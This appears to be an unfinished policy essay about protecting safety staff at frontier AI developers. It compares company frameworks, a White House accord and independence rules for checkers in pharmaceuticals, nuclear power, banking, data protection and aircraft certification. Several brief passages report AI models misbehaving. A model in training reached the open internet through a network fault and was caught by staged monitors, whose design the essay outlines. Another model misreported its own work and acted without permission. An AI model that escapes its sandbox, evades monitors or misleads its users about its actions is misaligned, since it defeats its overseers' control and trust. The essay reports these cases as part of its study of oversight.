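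Anthropic's policy once had a similar rule. The first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that version 3 abandons the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and backing California's AI safety law.

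The company may have behaved well and also given up a promise that required it to. Giving up such promises can be defended, since a company that fixes its thresholds years in advance may halt a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. But staff who want a delay are in a weaker position without a written promise, because they can no longer say the company would be breaking its word and must instead persuade an executive that waiting is a good idea.

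### What the December 2025 scores measured

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passages it was based on, the reasoning and suggested improvements, so readers can check the scores.

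Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks | 17% | 39% |

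Governance has the widest gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas nobody has worked out how to measure some AI risks. If so, a lack of know-how is a poor excuse for not giving safety staff more independence, since most companies could do it with existing methods.

The companies scored lowest on independent oversight. Other dangerous industries often have an executive whose only job is managing risk. The median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), scored 0%. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% for internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's own controls work and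 reports to the board.

These scores measure only what companies have written down. A company where executives always listen to evaluators would get no credit for it unless the practice was documented, and a company whose risk officer is ignored could still score well. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since, so its 34% applies to an older version. OpenAI's framework is still the one they scored.

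They also found that companies often left themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as pausing development. This may be practical when the technology is so uncertain, but there could also be a legal reason. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, which safety employees can't do much with.

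### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 could raise some of those scores, because its signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) promised something like internal audit. The two-page document sets out four layers: controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls have to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The internal team and the outside auditor each check the controls. The board committee hears from both, and from the people who run the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

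The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates at first. The companies later agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

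The board committee is the most useful layer for safety staff because a team that reports to it can go around the chief executive. OpenAI's evaluators have no such route under the company's own framework. If the former employees who said in February that xAI had no functioning safety organisation were right, even an internal safety team would be a large change there.

But neither the four layers nor the deadlines give anyone the power to block a release. The committee has to make sure the company fixes problems, and the company can do that after launch. It could release a model, read the internal team's report the next day and fix the fault within a month without breaking any of its promises.

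With no rule about who may dismiss the internal team, an executive who found the team too strict could replace its members, and the company would still have a team. Requiring board approval for appointments and dismissals would fill part of this gap. The companies are free to include this requirement in their own standards, but none of the six has promised to.

### What safety staff can see

OpenAI can see far more of what its models do than it could in July 2026. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs, all evaluations and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring works in stages:

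1. Small detectors called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Other AI models read its reasoning and check how it uses tools.
3. Investigative agents go through the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.
4. Human responders receive the alert and can act on it.

A case from September suggests that this can work on a live run. A model in training reached the open internet by exploiting a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, because the engineers did not know in advance what they were looking for. But it is a single case, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

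The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Safety staff with a right to inspect every run will still see only what the company devotes computing power to recording, so the executives who allocate chips also affect how much there is to inspect.

OpenAI has said much more about what its monitors cover than about which employees may see the results. Any employee may request a summary, but it covers only test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so an evaluator who wanted to know how a model behaved in a training run last month would need someone to open the logs. Companies have good security reasons to restrict full logs, which could teach a thief or a spy a lot about how to build the model, but they could still give named safety staff standing access.

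The rules are also looser for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers an internal agent if it is a substantial advance on what came before. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Calvin says Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on internal use.

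This matters because companies increasingly use their strongest models to build the next ones, and a faulty model could damage its successors before any customer sees it. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to describe how they use the model, including in developing other models. Neither specifies what companies have to reveal, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*.

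Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies to answer, including how long internal models work without a person steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who has access to the models, and which uses the company forbids. Safety researchers would want the answers as much as regulators would, and Charnock and colleagues note that disclosure would also reassure safety teams and directors inside the company.

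They accept that some answers could reveal trade secrets, or push rivals to speed up by showing how much computing power a company was spending on its own research. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. That would work for the public, but staff would need a separate rule, because a company can give a regulator the details and still withhold them from its own evaluators.

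### Choosing to wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had forced the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Smaller research projects continued.

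An evaluator with a veto over releases could hardly achieve as much as a chief executive who holds back training, because a veto applies to one model at one moment, usually after the company has paid to train it. If all executives always showed such restraint, staff would have much less need for rights of their own.

A voluntary delay is weak because the people who chose it can also end it. In January, Anthropic's leaders may decide that the security work is good enough, or that a rival has moved ahead and they can't wait any longer. Amodei writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes laws that would let the government block risky training. Those laws would not give any formal say to a safety researcher who thought the work was unfinished.

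OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra has the same weakness, even though it began with staff. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

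Altman's explanation makes the case less encouraging as a precedent. A model that misleads its users is both dangerous and a bad product, so safety and sales staff had reason to want the same thing. A consent right would matter more for a model that customers would love but evaluators thought was dangerous.

It would also matter more at a company that was behind its competitors. When OpenAI cancelled the release, thezvi argued that Anthropic was in a position to hold back too, because its best model was clearly ahead. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment Anthropic made after the White House accord, "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic's leaders believe that, their willingness to wait depends partly on being in front.

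## How do other dangerous industries protect the people who check safety?

Drug makers, nuclear plant operators, banks and aircraft manufacturers also make money faster when safety checks are short. In each of these industries, the law gives some of the people who do these checks rights that their managers can't withdraw at will. European privacy law and German workplace safety law do the same. None of the six systems makes the checkers fully independent, and one of them, under which Boeing employees certified aircraft for the US government, failed badly.

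### A signature on every batch of medicine

The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every company that makes medicines in the European Union to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". The Qualified Person is an expert with prescribed scientific training who checks each batch before it goes on sale. They "must certify" in a register that the batch meets the legal requirements, and the company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Nobody may release a batch without the Qualified Person's signature, which gives them a consent right.

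Suppose a manager wants to ship a doubtful batch and the Qualified Person refuses. The manager could look for someone more agreeable, just as Ines's manager could in the hypothetical launch. But if a company replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly, it must inform the regulator immediately, and EU law lets inspectors enter its premises at any time. The directive doesn't forbid the dismissal, but a company that dismisses its Qualified Person during a dispute can expect the regulator to ask why. The company must also supply the facilities the person needs to do the job.

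National authorities must also hold Qualified Persons to their duties, through official measures or a professional code, so someone who signs carelessly to please an employer risks their career. An exception weakens this arrangement by allowing a manufacturer who has the right qualifications to act as the Qualified Person for their own business.

It is hard to say how many bad batches these experts stop, because refused batches never reach patients and companies have no reason to announce them. Some of their failures are public. In July 2018, regulators across Europe began recalling blood-pressure tablets made with one Chinese manufacturer's valsartan, because it contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contamination probably began with a 2012 change in the production process. Qualified Persons had certified affected batches for years because the standard tests did not look for NDMA.

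A Qualified Person has a written specification to test against, but an AI evaluator often has to work out what to look for as well, so an evaluator's signature would be weaker evidence that a product is safe. The EU may change the wording of its rules, since the European Parliament (2024) has backed a new directive to replace the 2001 one.

### Freedom from cost and schedule at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation protects a department instead of a single signatory. A plant's quality assurance staff audit and inspect work that affects safety, and Appendix B of the reactor regulations requires them to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". That wording was still in force on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used it since at least 2009, when it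 appeared in the agency's slides on quality assurance (NRC, 2009).

The staff must also have enough authority to find problems, propose solutions and check that colleagues have carried them out. They must report to managers senior enough to guarantee that authority. The rule does not protect individuals from dismissal, which is a matter for whistleblower law.

Pressure to meet launch dates caused several of the disputes at OpenAI. The nuclear rule, Appendix B, addresses that kind of pressure by requiring operators to organise themselves so that a project's delays or costs do not influence the people who inspect it.

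The rule also binds the operator as a condition of its licence. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that operators must apply Appendix B to activities that affect safety-related equipment, and must control changes to their quality programmes. Changes that weaken a programme need the commission's approval first, so an operator can't quietly rewrite it to suit a late project.

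A well-worded rule did not always protect inspectors. Appendix B was in force when the Cincinnati Gas & Electric Company built the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio. In 1981 the commission fined the company $200,000 for false quality records, harassment of quality inspectors, and other faults. The company later converted the nearly finished plant to burn coal. When the commission's staff studied Zimmer and similar failures in 1984, they mostly blamed utilities whose managers could not control a nuclear project, not the text of the rule. American reactors have run more safely since then, but nobody can credit this rule in particular because so much else changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

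Nuclear plant operators may soon be able to choose which quality rules they follow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations, and Power Magazine reports that the commission's proposal of 1 July 2026 combines 17 separate measures. According to the NRC, operators could opt for a new, internationally aligned quality standard. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), describes another option, a new appendix of "streamlined" quality criteria. If either alternative leaves out the phrase about cost and schedule, an operator could avoid the guarantee by choosing that alternative. In March, according to ANS's *NRC news*, officials said they were on target to have the new rules ready by 23 November.

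### Data protection officers and the stated reason for a dismissal

Many organisations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors whether they obey it. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the officer takes no instructions on how to do the job and reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for performing these tasks, a rule that the EU's highest court quoted in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). The organisation must also give the officer resources and access to the data it handles.

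The officer therefore has a protected position and the power to inspect, but the company does not need the officer's consent and can ignore the advice after hearing it.

The protection against dismissal also has a gap. It covers only dismissal for doing the job, so an employer can give a different reason for removing an awkward officer. German law closes much of this gap by requiring a serious reason for any dismissal. Under section 6(4) of Germany's data protection act, which Conventus Law quotes in translation, an employer may not end the officer's employment without "just cause to terminate without notice". German courts normally reserve that standard for serious matters such as theft or gross misconduct. The rule applies to private companies that German law requires to have an officer.

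The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer with ordinary notice, citing a restructuring. According to the law firm Wiggin, the German courts found that her position protected her from ordinary dismissal and that a restructuring was not just cause. The company appealed, and the Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

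On 22 June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*. But national law may not keep an officer in place who has lost the professional qualities for the job or does not do it properly, according to the judgment as quoted by Mondaq. This limit seems right, because protecting incompetent officers would damage the work the protection is meant to secure.

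In Germany, a data protection officer's dismissal without just cause is void, and the officer keeps the job. Without such a rule, an employer can break the protection cheaply. A Brussels labour court found that an employer had failed to prove that it dismissed its officer for reasons unrelated to the role. Placing the burden of proof on the employer helps, since the employer holds the files. But neither the GDPR nor Belgian law fixes compensation for such a case, and according to Chambers, the officer asked for three months' salary and got it. A large company might well pay that much to avoid an argument with its data protection officer.

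*X-FAB Dresden* concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the company's works council, the body that staff elect to represent them. The CJEU held that an officer has a conflict of interest if a second post involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, and left the German courts to apply this to the facts. The same test would be awkward for AI developers whose head of safety both manages the engineers who build the safeguards and judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

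Under a German-style rule, OpenAI would have had to give the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 its reason in writing if they asked, and prove the facts behind that reason if they sued. The rule would not have settled whether the researchers had mishandled information.

### The bank's head of risk

A bank's head of risk, often called the chief risk officer, works out how much the bank could lose and warns when its bets are too large. Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove this person "without prior approval" of its management body in its supervisory function, which in practice means the supervisory board or the directors who do not run the bank from day to day. The European Banking Authority (2022) has explained that the risk team must also be able to report to those directors independently of senior management and warn them about particular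 risks. The head of risk should be an independent senior manager.

These rules provide protected standing and a direct reporting line. They don't give the head of risk a general veto over loans or trades.

Article 76 of the EU directive also covers resources, which few of the other systems do in any detail. It requires a bank's management body to ensure that the bank devotes "adequate resources" to managing its material risks. Under a similar rule, the directors would have been responsible for finding the computing power that Ines lacked.

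Regulators also hear about departures. In Luxembourg, for instance, banks must notify the financial regulator when a chief risk officer, chief compliance officer or chief internal auditor takes up or leaves the post (CSSF, 2022). A regulator that is notified can ask the departing officer what happened.

People in banking pay close attention to the wording of governance rules. When the European Banking Authority (EBA) consulted on new governance guidelines, one respondent objected that the draft had dropped the word "independent" from a passage on how banks should organise themselves. The objection, published on the EBA's website as *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, acknowledged that the draft stressed independence elsewhere but asked for consistent wording.

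A rule on removing a safety officer doesn't help if the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank not covered by these EU rules, had no chief risk officer for most of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Drug makers have a stricter duty, since they must have a Qualified Person at all times.

### Did independent risk managers reduce bank losses?

Banking is one of the few industries where researchers have been able to compare large numbers of companies with strong and weak safety functions. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) used the published filings of large American bank groups from 1995 to 2010 to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's.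 An experienced and active risk committee on the board also raised the score.

They then compared the index with several measures of how the banks fared, including tail risk, which is how badly a bank's shares did on its worst days. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next.

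Strong risk officers were not assigned to banks at random, so they may not be the reason those banks took less risk. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by looking at how the same bank's risk changed as its score changed, and by using the previous year's score. These methods reduce the problem but can't eliminate it, since a board that becomes more cautious over time can change both the score and the risk.

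The index also combines rank, pay and the quality of the board committee, so the study does not show whether a rule against dismissal would help on its own. The EU's removal rule did not apply to these banks. A measure based on share prices captures harm to shareholders, but the worst harm from an AI system might fall on people who own no shares in the company.

I still consider the study moderately good evidence that rank and access to the board matter, because its results are consistent across several measures, including losses in a severe crisis that most banks had not expected. No comparable study of AI developers is possible yet, because there are too few frontier developers and the catastrophes in question have not happened.

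### German safety specialists and the works council

Germany's 1973 workplace safety law, the Arbeitssicherheitsgesetz (ASiG), requires employers to appoint works doctors and safety specialists to advise on accidents and illness at work. Under section 8, they take no instructions on how to apply their expertise, and employers may not disadvantage them for doing their job (*Gesetz über Betriebsärzte, Sicherheitsingenieure und andere Fachkräfte für Arbeitssicherheit*, 1973, official copy from Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg).

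Section 8 also lets the specialist take a proposed safety measure straight to the employer's top management if the head of the site rejects it. If top management also rejects it, they must give the specialist their reasons in writing and send a copy to the works council. The specialist still can't stop the work, but the refusal and the reasons for it are on record. An AI developer could copy this rule with little effort.

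The ASiG gives safety specialists protected standing. Under section 9, the employer also needs the consent of the elected works council to appoint or remove them, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a trade union foundation. The employer needs the same consent to widen or narrow their duties. This matters because a manager who can't dismiss a troublesome specialist might otherwise take the sensitive work away.

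An employer might try to evade section 9 by dismissing a works doctor without formally revoking the appointment. In a 1988 case of this kind, the Federal Labour Court held that the dismissal is void without the works council's consent, at least if the employer's reasons are inseparable from the person's work as a works doctor, according to Haufe's *Kündigung eines Betriebsarztes*.

The words "at least" left open what happens when the employer gives an unrelated reason. The system also requires a works council, which might have its own motives, such as protecting jobs at a plant that a strict specialist wants to close for repairs. The legal cases don't show how often specialists keep quiet to stay on good terms with the employer.

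### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees do this work in a unit that holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing needs their approval for the work they cover, which gives them a consent right, and they see the engineering up close. But Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

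In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a Boeing survey from November 2016, at the height of the aircraft's certification, which a whistleblower gave to the committee. More than 520 unit members took part. Of those who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group, or about three in ten of all who answered, reported more than one such situation.

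The unit members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as Boeing's experts and the government's representatives. When the committee asked about the survey in 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97% of the employees understood how to report undue pressure. That may have been accurate, but a large share of the staff felt the pressure even though they knew how to report it.

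The survey recorded what people believed and does not show that any of them signed something they thought was unsafe. It is still good evidence, because Boeing ran it and had no reason to want a high figure.

A clearer example of a checker failing to act involves an alert that warns pilots when an aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. These sensors measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on more than 80% of its 737 MAX aircraft. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, to coincide with a new version of the aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines about the fault. The committee believes a working alert might have helped the crew or mechanics notice a faulty sensor before the first crash. Boeing and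 the FAA did not class the alert as critical to safety, and the employee may have sincerely agreed with them.

The FAA was under pressure too. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that several Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf had failed to alert it to possible safety problems. It also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so an employee who resisted the company could not be sure of the government's support.

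In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million. According to the FAA, employees in two Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) units had reported for almost two years to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions, so the reporting line meant to separate them from the business had failed. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) describes the agency's allegations that managers harassed people to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them. When one manager filed a report about undue pressure, Boeing refused to interview that manager for a promotion.

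The FAA also found that, despite the pressure, the unit members had made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. Their authority to certify therefore gave some protection even without secure standing, as long as they were willing to withstand the pressure.

Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle the cases, according to HSToday, which is about 1% of the list price of a single 737 MAX.

### What changed after the 2020 law

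The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed at the end of 2020, prohibits interference with unit members and allows larger fines. Interference includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence a unit member improperly. It also includes conflicting duties, which addresses the dual role that unit members complained about in the survey.

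The first half of the definition covers a manager who shouts at an inspector, but probably not one who gives the inspector a mediocre performance review six months after an argument. Such quiet punishment is hard to prove, and it is the kind that safety staff at an AI developer would be most likely to face.

The 2020 law also set up an expert panel, whose report the FAA published in February 2024. By then Boeing had restructured the ODA to separate it from the business units, created an ombudsperson for unit members and trained its managers not to interfere. The panel found that these changes had not removed the risk to people's careers. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for.

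Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who had power over the engineer's pay and career, also helped assess the engineer's work for the government each year. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working and received none. Executives had little financial reason to prioritize safety, since product safety made up only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

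FAA staff told the panel that FAA managers, too, were still making agreements with Boeing that overruled the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, reported that two workers it represents resisted heavy pressure from the company and later received damaging performance reviews. Boeing had sent the FAA a report on the matter but refused to show it to the union, which filed a complaint with the federal labour board to get it. This is only the union's version, but it fits the pattern the panel described.

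The pressure continued after the law came into force. The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, most of them production faults. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This happened about three years after Congress banned such behaviour, but the FAA found out and included it in the proposed fines.

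The FAA's strongest response was to take back from Boeing the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing's and the agency's inspections found comparable production quality over the next eight months, and Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates on 20 July 2026.

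The alternating weeks were a sensible and rare test because they compared company staff with government staff on the same production lines. They are good evidence that Boeing's inspectors can judge an aircraft properly, but weaker evidence that those inspectors can refuse one when a delivery is late, because Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing results.

### What the six systems share

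All six protections are legal duties. A company that breaks one risks a fine, having a dismissal declared void, or losing its permission to operate. It can't remove the duty by rewriting its own policy, as AI developers have done with their frameworks. Most of the protections also attach the duty to a particular person, which lets outsiders tell when that person has gone. The main exception is nuclear quality assurance, where Appendix B covers a department.

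The systems differ most in what happens when a company wants to remove a checker.

| Who checks | Can they stop the work? | What limits their removal? | Does the regulator hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person in a drug company | Yes, batch by batch | No limit in the EU directive | Yes, immediately if the change is unexpected |
| Quality assurance staff at a US nuclear plant | Not under the independence rule | No limit in that rule | Only of changes to the quality programme |
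| Data protection officer | No | The GDPR, and in Germany the need for just cause | It holds the officer's contact details, so it should learn of a successor |
| Bank's head of risk | No general veto | The supervisory board's approval | Yes, in Luxembourg for example |
| German workplace safety specialist | No | The works council's consent | Not routinely, but the works council does |
| Boeing unit member | Yes, for the work the FAA delegates | The ban on interference | If someone reports interference |

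None of the systems in the table is strong in every column. The drug companies' system has the firmest veto, but EU rules don't limit dismissal of the people who hold it. The German specialists are hard to remove but have no veto. Boeing's unit members had sign-off authority and access, but the company undermined both through pay, promotion and the choice of supervisor. A frontier developer that gave its evaluators a veto and changed nothing else would repeat Boeing's arrangement without a regulator behind it.

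Notice to a regulator is probably the easiest of these features to add. The company only has to send a letter, and it can still dismiss a safety officer who is bad at the job. Neither the White House accord nor the deadlines that followed require such notice. But a letter only helps if the person who reads it is willing to act, and at the FAA some managers who should have supported the unit members sided with Boeing.

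## What would an insulated safety function inside an AI developer look like?

A frontier developer could write many of the protections for drug, bank and nuclear safety staff into its own rules without waiting for a law. Caputo's October 2024 proposal for OpenAI drew on independent US government agencies instead. His main example was the Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest on the government securities it owns, so Congress cannot cut its budget. A president also cannot easily remove its governors. The equivalents he proposed for OpenAI's safety teams were board approval of appointments, limits on removal and a separate fund.

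### Who controlled whom at OpenAI

Caputo concluded that an AI developer needs safety structures at two levels, the board and the teams, and that the teams should report directly to the board. He started from the case of OpenAI, whose board tried to oversee the company alone and failed. In November 2023 the directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned within days, and new directors replaced most of those who had voted him out. Almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by the time Caputo wrote.

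In 2024 the Preparedness Team's findings took a longer route. They went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed, and the group decided whether to pass a case on to executives and directors. If the testers found a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing nothing. Members also served one-year terms, which gave them little time to learn from earlier launches.

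The 2025 framework largely keeps these arrangements, but the organization around the group has changed more. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI denies that it has broken up its Preparedness Team, which Caputo wanted to protect. If it has, it did so without having to dismiss anyone, so a rule on removing safety staff would have to cover closing a team as well as firing people.

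The plan also depends on the board, whose members can change. New directors could repeal a tenure rule and dismiss the head of safety the next day. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who thinks any internal team will be swept away unless the company's basic structure includes a power that can check the chief executive.

A company can partly address this by requiring a second body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve changes to the rule. It can also announce changes publicly and delay them by some months. It can put the protection in the safety officer's contract, which new directors inherit, though an American court would usually award money for a breach rather than restore the job. These steps make a removal slow, public and expensive, but only a law could make it void, as German law does for data protection officers. Caputo himself thought AI developers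 would still need outside regulation.

### An inspector general

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates misconduct. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the agency head generally cannot stop an inquiry. Inspectors general can read the agency's records, and they report to Congress twice a year. In serious cases they can write an urgent report, which the agency head must pass to Congress within seven days. They do not run programmes and cannot order the agency to act.

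An AI developer could create a similar post that reports to the board safety committee and to someone outside the company. Such a post would have been useful in October 2026. OpenAI's security staff investigated the leak about Astra, and as far as is publicly known, nobody independent of management reviewed the decision to dismiss the three researchers. An inspector general could have read the server logs and told the directors whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

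The federal protection for inspectors general has a weakness that a company would probably copy. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could have given the notice and dismissed them again. A company charter that required only notice and reasons would offer no stronger protection.

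### Three layers of control, and the missing one

Banks and other large companies have long divided responsibility for risk into three layers, known as the three lines of defence. The people who run an activity control its everyday risks. At an AI developer, these are the engineers who train a model and build its filters. Specialists such as evaluators set the rules and check the engineers' work. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Each layer may relax because it expects another to catch mistakes. Having auditors does not remove that danger, but it makes someone responsible for looking for it.

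Most frontier developers' published frameworks lacked an audit layer in 2025. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what one would involve:

1. A chief audit executive, who reports to the board, ranks the company's risks.
2. This executive proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. Professional standards require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year.
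3. Auditors examine the chosen areas, using documents, interviews, incident records and, where the audit needs them, logs and test results.
4. They report what they found to the board and track whether the company repairs the faults.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decisions. In Ines's launch, auditors examining the model would test whether the hacking filter withstands attack. Those examining the surrounding systems would review monitoring and incident response, and might find the other team's earlier report of the same fault. Those examining governance would investigate why executives received a safety report that omitted the fault.

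Audits of models give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and last longer, but they are easier to fool. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit agency hacked in 2017, which had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not patched a known weakness.

Timing is the biggest problem with audits. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major AI model release every 110 days, so an annual audit could come three launches late. They suggest yearly audits for governance, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something goes wrong, and automated checks of logs and access controls in between. Even then, auditors mostly find out what went wrong last time, and they would not have stopped Ines's launch.

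### Who the auditors should be

| Staffing | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own employees | They know how things really work, and secrets stay inside | Outsiders may not trust them, and few people know both auditing and AI |
| A chief auditor on the staff, with outside specialists | Outsiders add skill and credibility, and the chief auditor can keep the most sensitive files | Nobody may be sure who is responsible for a finding |
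| An outside firm | It is quick to set up and has practised methods | More secrets leave the building, and the firm may also want to sell the company other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement for its flexibility. The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, began with an outside firm in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

The people best able to audit a safety system are often the people who built it. Engineers should not audit tools they recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves from a technical or safety team into audit. They do not say how long it should last. Brundage and colleagues, writing about outside auditors, want cooling-off periods in both directions, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Since few people are qualified, a long wait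 leaves some of their expertise unused. A sensible compromise is to let new auditors start immediately on teams where they have never worked.

Auditors should disclose what they were unable to inspect. Professional standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires a minimum level of access, from limited assurance. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This was a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it supports a weaker conclusion than direct inspection would.

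### What the EU's code of practice asks

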